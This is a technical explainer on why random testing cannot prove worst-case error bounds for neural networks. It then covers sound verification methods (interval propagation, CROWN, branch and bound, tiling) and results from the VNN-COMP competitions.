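With more inputs, a failure region can be wide and still have a tiny probability. Let a network have ten independent inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and let it fail badly whenever all ten are above 0.9. That covers a tenth of every input's range, but its probability is 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰. A million random tests hit it with a probability of about one in ten thousand, so 9,999 out of 10,000 such test runs come back clean. The rule of three then gives a failure rate below 3 in a million, which is true, and the requirement is violated all the same. For a 95% chance of hitting the region, one needs about 30 billion tests. (Importance sampling, which draws more often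 from suspicious regions, can estimate much lower rates with fewer tests.)

Whether this matters depends on who chooses the inputs. At a billion random requests a day, the network fails about once in ten days, which may be acceptable for some products. An attacker who knows about the region can cause a failure with every request. Researchers face the same limit when they use samples to test whether one part of the network, called a circuit, accounts for some behaviour.

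### Turning samples into a proof

A finite set of tests can prove a requirement if we also know how fast the error can change between them. Let e(x) be the error at x. A Lipschitz constant K is a number such that

|e(x) − e(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of allowed inputs. If every allowed input lies within a distance r of some tested input, then

E ≤ (largest error found) + K · r.

This settles whether the original network meets a tolerance of 0.3, which the crude bound of 1 left undecided. The network's error |x| − x² has a slope of at most 1, so K = 1. Every input is within 0.05 of one of twenty test points, at ±0.05, ±0.15 and so on up to ±0.95. The largest error at these points is 0.2475, at ±0.45 and ±0.55. The worst-case error is therefore at most 0.2475 + 0.05 = 0.2975, so the network meets the tolerance.

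Adding the bump leaves the errors at the twenty points unchanged, but it raises the maximum slope to about 1,001. The bound becomes 50.3, which is correct but too loose to be useful. Checking a tolerance of 0.3 would require a grid about a thousand times finer, with some 20,000 points. About 20 of those points would fall inside the bump and reveal the failure.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input lies between 0 and 1, distances are measured in the maximum norm, K = 10, and the largest error found is 0.1 below the tolerance, then r can be at most 0.1/10 = 0.01. The grid therefore needs a point every 0.02, or 50 along each axis.

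| Inputs | Test points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 312.5 million |
| 10 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 3,072 (a small photograph) | about 10⁵²¹⁹ |

At a billion runs a second, testing the grid for ten inputs takes about three years. Every two additional inputs multiply the time by 2,500.

The method also needs a valid K. One can calculate it from the weights by finding the most that each layer can stretch a distance and multiplying these limits together. In the small example, the first layer stretches distances by at most 1 and the second by at most 2, so the calculated limit for f is 2, twice the true value of 1. The excess multiplies across layers, so if each of ten layers adds an unnecessary factor of 2, K is 1,024 times too large, and a grid in ten dimensions needs about 10³⁰ times as many points.

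Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and even approximating it well is intractable in general. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, divide existing methods into those that scale to large networks without a guarantee and those that give a guarantee but don't scale. Their own algorithm gives a guarantee. They consider such methods essential despite the poor scaling, because they provide correct values for checking the scalable methods.

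The best-known scalable method is CLEVER, by Weng and colleagues. It estimates the Lipschitz constant from samples, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It draws batches of random inputs near a given example, computes the slope at each input and keeps the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima and uses that upper end as its estimate of the constant. This relies on the clustering of the maxima to indicate how much steeper the slope could get.

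This extrapolation can fail for the network with the bump. If we draw 500 inputs from the interval, in 50 batches of ten, the probability that none of them falls in the bump is about 61%. In that case all the batch maxima lie below 1, most of them not far below, and the fitted upper end is near 1. This is right for the original network but too small by a factor of 1,000 for the network with the bump, and anyone who uses it with the twenty-point grid will get an invalid proof that the error stays below 0.3. Extrapolation assumes that the unsampled part of the function resembles the sampled part, but we don't know whether it does.

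This problem also occurs outside contrived functions. Zhou, Shaikh and their co-authors cite work by Jordan and Dimakis, who found that CLEVER can significantly underestimate the constant K even on small networks. Underestimating K is more dangerous than overestimating it, because developers may approve a bad network rather than waste tests or reject a good one.

### How many samples any method needs

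Perhaps a cleverer choice of points could do better than a grid. Berner and colleagues proved that for learning it cannot do much better. In their setting, someone wants to reconstruct an unknown function on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ from its values at m points. All they know is that the function belongs to a class containing every ReLU network with d inputs, L layers (at least three), at most 3d units per layer, and limited weights. The limit is that in each layer the ℓq norm of the weights, and that of the biases, is at most c. (The ℓq norm is the q-th root of the sum of q-th powers of the absolute values. For q = ∞ it is the maximum norm.)

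If a method reconstructs every function in the class to within ε at every input, then

m ≥ (Ω / (32·d·ε))ᵈ,

where

Ω = cᴸ · (3d)^((L−1)(1−2/q)) / 48 for q ≥ 2, and

Ω = cᴸ · d^(1−2/q) / (8 · 3^(2/q)) for q ≤ 2.

Halving ε multiplies the required number of samples by 2ᵈ. Depth enters through cᴸ, which is raised to the power d, so for c above 1 the number also grows exponentially with the number of layers. The method may choose each point after seeing the earlier answers, use random numbers, and have unlimited computing time.

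With q = ∞ and ε = 1/1024, the formula for the number of samples simplifies to m ≥ 2ᵈ · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)), where d is the number of inputs and L the number of layers. For three layers and c = 1, the minimum is (6d)ᵈ, or 144 samples for two inputs, 24 million for five, and 6 × 10¹⁷ for ten. For 15 inputs, seven layers and c = 2, it is about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

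The proof uses bumps placed where there are no samples. With d inputs, a network can build a bump by adding one hat-shaped function per input, subtracting d − 1, and applying a ReLU. The result is positive only where every input is close to its chosen value. The proof divides the cube into at least 4m equal cells, each with room for one bump. The m samples fall in at most m of these cells, so most cells are empty. A bump of height h in an empty cell and the same bump upside down are both zero at every sample point, so a deterministic method receives identical data and must return the same answer for both. The two functions differ by 2h at the peak, so the answer is wrong by at least h for one of them. For randomised methods, the proof averages over the empty cells.

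Limiting the weights limits the network's slope, so a narrower bump has to be lower. The cells' width shrinks like m^(−1/d), and the maximum bump height h shrinks at the same rate. Solving for m in terms of the allowed error ε gives the power ε⁻ᵈ. The factor cᴸ appears because each extra layer can magnify the bump again.

By contrast, standard results in learning theory show that a number of samples polynomial in d is enough for a small mean squared error. In the more general version of the theorem, the worst-case error of the best method falls no faster than m^(−1/s), where m is the number of samples and s is the smaller of the number of inputs and a third of the network's width. For s = 10, cutting the worst-case error to a tenth can take ten billion times as many samples.

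Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed. They derive a Lipschitz constant from the weight limits and use the value at a nearby sample as the estimate for each unseen point. This takes at most (C/ε)ᵈ samples, where C depends on the architecture and the weight limits. The lower bound has the same power of ε, so a simple grid is close to the best possible in how its sample count grows as ε shrinks, although the constants in the two bounds differ a good deal.

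They also ran 8,640 experiments in which one network, the student, learned from samples of another, the teacher, whose weights they drew at random. The networks had one or three inputs, and they trained each student on between 100 and 100,000 samples. The maximum error was clearly larger than the mean error, and with one input it seemed to stop improving as the number of samples increased. In one example with 100 samples, the maximum was 0.0027 and the mean 0.00024, because the teacher had spikes between the samples. They measured the maximum on random points, so the true gap is at least as large as the one they found.

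The theorem applies only to ReLU networks and to the hardest function in the class, and whether typical functions are as hard remains open. Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. For example, if the unknown function is a polynomial in one variable of degree below m, then m samples determine it exactly.

The theorem is also about learning, whereas a tester already has the network. But its argument about identical data still applies to anyone who looks only at inputs and outputs. A network with a bump between the test points gives the same test results as one without the bump, so a tester who approves one must approve the other. Verifiers avoid this problem by reading the weights.

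### A sampling tool among the verifiers

The verification competition allows a rare direct comparison because one entrant, SobolBox by Sarthak Das, relies on sampling. SobolBox treats the network as a black box. It first tests Sobol points, which cover a region more evenly than random draws do, then runs a local optimiser from the points with the most extreme outputs to push those outputs further. If it finds a counterexample along the way, it returns that counterexample. Otherwise it takes the smallest and largest outputs found as the network's output range, and reports that the requirement holds if no value in that range violates it.

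That last step uses the largest error found in place of a proved bound. Das acknowledges this and describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

SobolBox came last of seven in 2025. The table shows its results on five sets of problems, next to the number of proofs and counterexamples found by α,β-CROWN, which settled every problem.

| Problem set | Inputs | Proofs credited | Counterexamples found | Penalties |
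|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic networks) | 2 | 15 of 15 | 17 of 17 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 59 of 59 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 118 of 139 | 43 of 47 | 1 |
| safeNLP (sentence filters) | 30 | 413 of 433 | 215 of 647 | 403 |
| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) | 2–100 | 0 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 33 |

On problems with two or four inputs, sampling matched the best verifier. On problems with 30 inputs, it found a third of the counterexamples and labeled nearly all the remaining problems safe. About half of those labels were wrong.

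The logic puzzles are designed to be hard for sampling. Each network encodes a formula whose variables are true or false, and a second output rules out any input whose values are not all exactly 0 or 1. Any counterexample must therefore be at a corner of the input cube, and there may be only one among billions of corners.

How well sampling works also depends on how sharply the function varies. A function that varies gently can be easy to sample even with many inputs, but nobody knows beforehand that it varies gently. On the power-grid problems, which have 22 to 402 inputs, SobolBox settled 57 of 69 without a penalty and came second to α,β-CROWN, which settled 63. Because false proofs can go unnoticed, the lack of penalties is only weak evidence that SobolBox's results were correct.

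The error count also depended on the allowance for rounding. The table uses the more lenient check, which accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by up to 0.000001. SobolBox made 437 errors in total under that check and 55 under the strict one, which had no such allowance. The difference of 382 comes entirely from the sentence filters, where the strict check credited SobolBox with 795 proofs. α,β-CROWN proved only 433 of the sentence-filter requirements and reported counterexamples to all the others, so at least 362 of the credited proofs contradicted one of its counterexamples.

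For 2026, Das added a global search and a further attack around the extremes, and SobolBox finished twelfth of thirteen. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program that Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline, finished ninth. It also starts with a search, using projected gradient descent, and returns any counterexample it finds. If it finds none, it computes a proved bound from the network's weights, and it returns "unknown" if that bound is too loose to decide the case.

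## Proving an upper bound on the error

Verifiers cover every allowed input at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. They start with the range of the inputs and work out a range for every activation and finally for the output. A calculated range may be wider than the true one but never narrower, so the method is sound. The difficulty is keeping the excess width small.

### Interval propagation

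The simplest method gives every number in the network a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and works forward from the input. For a layer z = Wx + b, let W⁺ hold the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then

u_z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b and l_z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b.

A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole calculation takes about as long as two ordinary runs of the network.

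In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, both ReLU inputs range from −1 to 1, and both activations range from 0 to 1. Interval propagation therefore gives their sum the range 0 to 2, although the true output |x| never exceeds 1. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval propagation includes it because it treats the two hidden values as independent, even though both depend on the same x.

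Large weights make the bounds from interval propagation looser. The network with the narrow bump at 0.8 multiplies some of its activations by 1,000, and interval propagation gives its output a range of −400 to 402, although the true maximum is 1.8.

### Linear relaxation

The loss shrinks if the verifier bounds each activation by a linear function of the input instead of a constant. Some ReLUs need no approximation. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its value through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it always returns zero. Such ReLUs are called stable. For an unstable one, with l < 0 < u, the straight line between the two ends of its graph lies above it:

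ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies below it: ReLU(z) ≥ αz.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives 1, the true maximum.

CROWN, a method from 2018, applies the same idea to whole networks by working backward from the output. Suppose the verifier already has a bound of the form y ≤ Σ aᵢ·ReLU(zᵢ) + d. Where aᵢ is positive, it replaces the ReLU by its upper line, and where aᵢ is negative, by its lower line. The result is linear in z, and since z = Wx + b, it is also linear in the activations of the layer before. Repeating this step down to the input gives

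y ≤ A·x + D.

If each input can move by at most δ from a central value x₀, the largest possible value of the right-hand side is A·x₀ + D + δ·Σ|Aⱼ|. The lines require l and u for every hidden value, which the verifier obtains by treating each hidden value as the output and running the same backward calculation, starting with the first layer. A loose range in an early layer therefore loosens the ranges in all later layers, including the output.

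Each lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1 and still give a valid bound, but the slopes affect how tight the bound is. In the example, the lower lines add up to f(x) ≥ (α₁ − α₂)x. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the right-hand side is x, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, it is 0, the true minimum of f. α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent on the lower bound, and the search can stop at any time because the bound is always valid. The competition tool α,β-CROWN optimises the slopes used to bound the ranges of hidden values as well as those used to bound the output.

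The verifiers CORA and PyRAT track the shared dependence on x with shapes called zonotopes. Both replace each ReLU with a line plus or minus an error term. In the example, ReLU(z) becomes z/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4. The sum is 1/2 ± 1/2, which is again the exact range from 0 to 1.

These methods work well on the running example but less well on the network with the bump. There, linear relaxation gives an upper bound on the maximum of 401 if the free slope is 0, and 361 with the best slope. Both bounds are valid, but even 361 is hardly better than the interval result.

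### Branch and bound

Relaxation is loose because it uses one line to cover both the on and off states of an unstable ReLU. Branch and bound treats the two states as separate cases. The ReLU at the centre of the bump switches on at x = 0.8, so splitting on it divides the inputs there. For inputs below 0.8, this ReLU is off, and so is the one that switches on at 0.801. The third, which switches on at 0.799, can reach at most 0.001, so it adds at most 1 to the output. The upper line for the output is now (2.6 + 0.8x)/1.8, which peaks at 1.8 when x = 0.8. For inputs above 0.8, the upper line is 5 − 4x, which also peaks at 1.8. This single split lowers the bound from 361 to the true maximum of 1.8.

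A different split would have achieved far less. Separating the negative inputs from the positive ones leaves a bound of about 321.

The verifier can bound the error against x² in the same way, using tangents to x² as lower lines. For the original network, the split at zero is enough. On the positive half, f(x) = x, and the tangent at 1/2 gives x² ≥ x − 1/4, so the error is at most 1/4. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the negative half. Testing had already found an error of 0.25 at x = 0.5, so the worst-case error is exactly 0.25. For the network with the bump, splits at zero and 0.8 give a bound of 1.16, which is also the exact worst-case error.

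Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, give the general algorithm:

1. Start a queue that contains only the original problem.
2. Take a case from the queue and compute its bound by relaxation. If the bound meets the requirement, the case is settled.
3. If it doesn't, pick an unstable ReLU and add two cases to the queue, one with this ReLU on and one with it off.
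4. If the queue is empty, the requirement is proved. If a case still fails when every ReLU in it has a fixed state, the requirement is refuted.

The two new cases together cover every input in the original case, so proving the bound for both also proves it for the original. The method is complete because the network is linear once all its ReLUs have fixed states, and a verifier can then compute the maximum exactly.

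Verifiers can also split the input ranges. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, which is manageable, but doing the same with the 3,072 numbers of a small photograph gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs for small problems and ReLUs for larger networks.

Assuming that a ReLU is on has two consequences. The ReLU becomes linear, and only inputs with z ≥ 0 belong to the case. Ordinary bound propagation uses the first consequence and ignores the second. β-CROWN includes the second through a multiplier β ≥ 0. If g is the linear upper bound, then

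max of g(x) over inputs with z(x) ≥ 0 ≤ max of g(x) + β·z(x) over all inputs,

because β·z(x) is never negative within the case. Suppose z = x, the inputs run from −1 to 1, and the upper bound is g(x) = 1 − x. Its maximum is 2, at x = −1, but that input isn't part of the case. With β = 1 the expression becomes 1 − x + x = 1, which is the right answer. For a ReLU that is off, the verifier subtracts β·z instead. Each split gets its own β, and gradient steps adjust these multipliers together with the slopes α. As with the slopes, every permitted value gives a valid bound. Graphics processors can run this calculation for many cases in parallel.

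An older approach hands the whole problem to a general optimisation program. For an unstable ReLU with input z and output y, it adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the conditions force y = z, and if a = 0, they force y = 0, so this mixed-integer encoding is exact. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the last two conditions allow y to be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line given earlier. Solvers start from this looser problem and branch on the values of a, so tight values of l and u help here too. α,β-CROWN uses the encoding for smaller networks, with ranges that α-CROWN has tightened.

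The 2026 competition shows how much splitting contributes. Its ACAS Xu problems include 139 true requirements. SuperSimple, which uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved 54 of them. Agate, which combines plain interval propagation with input splitting, proved 85. α,β-CROWN, which combines good relaxations with splitting, proved all 139.

### Why the problem is hard in general

With K unstable ReLUs, branch and bound may have to examine 2ᴷ cases. A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this kind of growth on every network, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved in 2017.

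The competition's logic puzzles show why. Each one starts from a 3-SAT formula, which is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is a standard hard problem. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. A single ReLU can check the example clause, because ReLU(B − A − C) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these ReLUs, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. The second output is the sum of xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) over all inputs, which is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that looks for an input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 is therefore trying to solve the formula. As Kaulen and colleagues note, the network needs only c + 2v ReLUs for a formula with v variables and c clauses.

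A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could thus be used to solve 3-SAT quickly, along with thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The theorem concerns the hardest networks of each size as the size grows, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of states. The first attempts to verify them took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Three tools also solved all 100 logic puzzles, although the puzzles come from the family used to prove hardness. Quick bounds are also possible, since relaxation always produces a valid one, but tightening that bound to the true worst-case error may take exponential time.

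But the theorem also means that no small size guarantees success. A network with a few hundred ReLUs can defeat every known verifier.

### What verifiers solve today

VNN-COMP's organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Contributors set a time limit for each of their problems, and the limits for a set normally total at most six hours. Tools gain points for correct answers and lose many more for wrong ones, with no bonus for finishing early. On each set, the tool with the most points receives a score of 100 and the others are scored in proportion, so a set of 12 problems counts as much as one of 1,080. The entrants vote on which sets belong to the main track.

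In 2025 the main track had 16 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT (1,430.2), PyRAT (1,228.4) and CORA (987.2). By the counts in the published tables, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%. The share is 92% without the 1,080 problems on the sentence filters, which have only 4,000 parameters.

The table shows the winner's results on selected sets from both tracks, in order of network size.

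| Problem set, 2025 | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone controller) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CORA (simple image classifiers) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 153 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
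| TinyImageNet (image classifiers) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 (large image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The 2026 competition, whose results the organisers presented in July, had 24 sets of problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 of 2,400 points. It settled 160 of 200 problems on CIFAR-100, up from 129, though part of the rise may be luck because the set uses randomly drawn images. It settled only 38 of 60 problems in a new set, which Konstantin Kaulen had deliberately filled with problems that α,β-CROWN solved slowly or failed to solve.

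A newcomer called Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 problems, compared with the winner's 3,164, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it. PyRAT and NeuralSAT, both the product of years of research, scored 1,813.6 and 1,725.5.

### Why parameter count misleads

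The largest network in the table, VGGNet16, has a perfect score, while the transformers, about 2,000 times smaller, have the lowest. One explanation is the size of the input region. The VGGNet16 requirements allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel can change, most hidden values barely change, so most ReLUs are stable and the network is nearly linear over the region. A proof for that region shows very little about how the network, with its 138 million parameters, behaves on different images. The perfect score is also based on only 18 problems, which is a small sample.

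Transformers are also harder to verify because they multiply activations by one another and pass them through exponentials, and both operations need looser approximations than a ReLU does. The contributors had already made these transformers easier to verify by limiting them to two or three layers and replacing one of the usual normalisation steps with a simpler one. However, the 62.5% score understates how often verification succeeds, because it comes from the filtered photographs described earlier, which exclude the easiest ones.

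The same function can be easy or hard to bound, depending on how the network computes it. For x between 1 and 3, the functions ReLU(x) and 2 + ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x) are identical, but the first has one stable ReLU and the second has two unstable ones. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites networks in a similar way, making stable ReLUs unstable without changing the outputs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the problems in a set that mixed rewritten networks with their originals.

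Training has a large effect too. Kaulen trained two image classifiers with the same wide architecture on the same data. He trained and checked one for changes of up to 2/255 in each input value, and the other for changes of up to 8/255.

| Wide classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Proved accuracy | Verifier timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes up to 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Changes up to 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

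Proved accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly, with a proof that no permitted change alters the result. The second network was much easier to verify, even though its regions were four times as wide in every direction, but it was also much less accurate. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but those networks may perform worse.

The number of unstable ReLUs in the region and how strongly they affect the output would be a better guide than the parameter count, but this number isn't known until the verifier has computed the ranges.

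### Faster clipping and branching

Much recent progress comes from reducing the number of cases. The 2025 version of α,β-CROWN added a method called Clip-and-Verify, which discards the parts of a case that a linear bound has already settled. For example, between 0 and 0.8, the error of the network with the bump lies below the line 0.64 + 0.65x. If the tolerance is 1, the error is within it for every input from 0 to about 0.55, so the verifier only has to examine the rest. It can then recompute the hidden ranges on this smaller region, which narrows them and makes more ReLUs stable. The tool's developers report that clipping cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half when they verified Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controlled system settles into a stable state.

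Other researchers have studied how to choose the split, which made the difference between 321 and 1.8 in the example above. The standard rule in α,β-CROWN, filtered smart branching, picks a few promising ReLUs, tries a split on each, and keeps the one that improves the bound most. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look two splits ahead. Because this is slow, they do it only at the start of the search, where a bad choice causes the most repeated work.

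They added the method to two verifiers. In Marabou, one version counts how many other ReLUs become stable in each of a split's two cases, a and b, and scores the split as ab/(a + b + 1). This favours balanced splits, so 5 and 5 score 2.3, while 9 and 1 score 0.8. On one set of problems, Marabou solved 47 of 235 instead of 30, a gain of 57%. On the digit classifiers, however, the gains were mostly below 5%, and in two of eight comparisons it solved slightly fewer problems. In α,β-CROWN, which already had the better rule, lookahead reduced the time by an average of 15% to 24% on problems that needed branching, and solved two more problems out of 1,072.

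Looking ahead has a fixed cost. One easy problem went from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, while a hard one fell from 538 to 66.

Ren and colleagues save time by skipping cases. As a verifier fixes more ReLUs along one branch of the search, the bound usually improves until it meets the requirement. Their program, BMiner, fixes several ReLUs at once instead of checking the bound after every split. It doubles the step until a check succeeds, then searches backward for the first split where the check succeeds. If that split is 100 levels down, the standard method computes 101 bounds to reach it, while BMiner computes about 15. A second version predicts where that split will be from how quickly the bound is improving.

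The bound does not always improve, because α-CROWN may choose worse slopes after a split. In the five networks studied, the bound improved at every step along 72% to 99% of branches. An exception slows BMiner but does not make it unsound, since it still needs a valid bound for every remaining case. On 500 problems, BMiner reduced average running time by 17% to 30%, with a maximum reduction of 44.7%.

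These savings are useful but small next to exponential growth. If each further split doubles the number of cases, saving a quarter of the time allows less than half an extra split in the same total time. The eightfold speedup on the hard problem allows three.

### Replacing proved ranges with sampled ones

Loose ranges for the hidden values are the main reason the final bound is too high. PT-LiRPA, which Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli published in 2025, runs the network on random inputs, records the range of each hidden value, and uses these sampled ranges to draw the lines for the relaxation. Sampled ranges are usually much narrower than proved ones, so more ReLUs count as stable and the final bound is lower. However, the result is no longer a proof, and Marzari et al. describe the guarantee as probabilistic.

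The method can fail on the network with the bump. Suppose another layer takes the network's output and computes ReLU(output − 1.5). Before any splitting, the proved upper limit for the value entering this ReLU is 359.5. The true maximum is 0.3, but the value is positive on only 0.03% of the inputs, so 1,000 random samples miss all of those inputs about three times in four. When that happens, the method treats the ReLU as permanently off and reports a false upper bound of 0.

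Sampled ranges give a bound that holds for most inputs. It can fail only on inputs where some hidden value leaves its range, because all the lines are valid on the others. Suppose there are 1,000 unstable ReLUs, so we have to estimate 2,000 limits from samples. With 12.2 million random inputs, we can be 99% confident that each limit fails on at most one input in a million. Together, the limits fail on at most 0.2% of inputs, so the bound holds on at least 99.8%.

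Ordinary random testing gives a stronger guarantee for the same effort. If all 12.2 million outputs meet the tolerance, the failure rate is below 4 in 10 million with the same confidence, because testers have to make only one such statement instead of 2,000. This simple count may overstate the risk of using sampled ranges, since a hidden value can leave its range without breaking the final bound. The calculated bound also usually lies above the largest output found, but this safety margin is not guaranteed to be wide enough.

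The verifier NNV has a mode for larger networks that relies on conformal prediction, another sampling method with only probabilistic guarantees. In the 2025 competition, NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 requirements as proved, probably using this mode. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers conflict with a counterexample. Under the stricter of the organisers' two checks, NNV still received full marks on this set, which accounted for nearly all the points the overall winner lost. Under the more lenient check, the organisers penalised NNV for 19 wrong answers, and its score on the set fell to zero.

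## Checking a network against a reference over its whole input range

Most requirements in the verification competition cover only a small region around one recorded example. Bounding the error over a whole operating range requires the correct answer for every input in that range. For camera images, no formula gives this answer from the pixels, which is why people train networks to estimate it.

*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, by Yichen Yang and Martin Rinard, derives the reference for each image from the situation that produced it. A few numbers, called the state, describe the situation, for example where a camera stands and which way it points. An observation process, such as a simulated camera, turns each state into the images that state can produce. The state contains the correct answer for those images, so it provides their reference.

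### Tiling

Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, has five steps:

1. Divide the states into small tiles that together cover all of them.
2. For each tile, find a range [l, u] that contains the true answer.
3. Find the range of every pixel over the tile. Together these ranges form a box that contains every image the tile can produce.
4. Bound the network's output over the box with any sound verifier, which gives a range [l′, u′].
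5. Take max(u′ − l, u − l′) as the error bound for the tile. The largest of these bounds holds for every state.

In the running example, the state and the input are both x, the network computes |x|, and the reference is x². On a tile from a to a + w, with a ≥ 0, the output is at most a + w and the reference is at least a². The error bound is therefore a + w − a². Since a − a² peaks at 1/4 when a = 1/2, the bound over all tiles is 1/4 + w. (The other difference, u − l′, never exceeds w, and the negative half is a mirror image.)

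| Tile width w | Tiles on [−1, 1] | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.26 |

Proving a tolerance of 0.3 thus takes 40 tiles. On the critical tile, from 0.5 to 0.55, the output reaches 0.55 and the reference starts at 0.25. These values occur at opposite ends of the tile, so no single input has an error of 0.3, but step 5 compares them anyway. For the same reason, even a perfect network would get a positive bound, equal to the range of the true answer on the widest tile.

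Tiles cover the whole input range, without the gaps that test points leave. With exact output ranges, the same 40 tiles give an error bound of 1.24 for the network with the narrow bump, close to its true worst-case error of 1.16.

If the reference is a smooth formula, the tiles can be much larger. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* replaces the reference on each tile with its tangent plus a range for the remainder, then uses a verifier to compare the network with this replacement. For x² on a tile with centre c and width w, the tangent is c² + 2c(x − c), and the remainder (x − c)² lies between 0 and w²/4. The bound becomes 1/4 + w²/4, so five tiles of width 0.4 are enough to prove an error of at most 0.29. The method splits a tile only if the remainder is too large or the verifier returns a counterexample that does not hold for the true formula. For a spacecraft model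 with seven variables, it proved that the error was within the tolerance in 95 seconds, while an older solver that works directly with the nonlinear formulas had not finished after an hour.

A failure in some boxes doesn't invalidate the proofs for the others. For a network that predicts 50 future steps of a simple system, the same method proved that the network stays within a tolerance of 0.1 on 99.03% of the input range, and it found 29 counterexamples in the rest. The network's mean squared error of 0.002 does not show where those failures are.

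### A camera on a road

Yang and Rinard's main case is a flat, straight road with a centre line and two side lines. A camera at a fixed height can shift sideways by up to 40 units from the centre line (a unit is roughly 5 cm) and turn by up to 60° either way. The network estimates the camera's offset and angle from a 32 × 32 pixel greyscale image. Yang and Rinard divided the range of offsets and angles into 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles, each 0.1 units by 0.1°. A solver found the largest and smallest estimates of both quantities for each tile, taking about 15 hours in total on 40 processors.

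| | Offset | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units | 4.08° |
| Proved bound, all states | 12.66 units | 7.13° |
| Proved bound, 99% of states | 2.65 units | 3.69° |

The true worst offset error is therefore between about 46 and 63 cm, on a road with lanes 2.5 m wide. An error that large would be alarming in a car, but the large bounds are confined to a small part of the input range, and the tiles show where. Sampling found large errors in most of the same places, so the large bounds there come mainly from the network's actual errors rather than from looseness in the proof.

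Besides the mismatch in step 5, the boxes in step 3 loosen the bounds. They let each pixel vary independently, so they include images that no camera position could produce. Smaller tiles reduce both effects. Larger tiles don't always save time. Above a width of 0.2, the total time rose again because more ReLUs became unstable and each problem took longer to solve.

Yang and Rinard therefore also let the tile size vary. They started with a width of 0.2 and split every tile that failed or timed out into four, down to a width of 0.05. With the 99% figures in the table as tolerances, they verified 99.7% of the states in about 9 hours, compared with 45.5 hours for the same share using uniform tiles of width 0.05.

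Their second case adds random noise. A laser scanner measures the distance along 1,024 beams, and a network decides whether a sign is square, triangular or round. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no finite box can contain every possible measurement. Yang and Rinard widened each range by five standard deviations, which contains all 1,024 readings with probability above 99.9%. They proved the network's answer correct for 98.6% of the states, subject to that probability.

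### Flagging inputs outside the range

The guarantee covers only images that some state in the range can produce. Tiler stores its boxes, so a deployed system can check whether a new image lies in any of them. If it lies in none, no state in the range could have produced it, and the system can flag the image.

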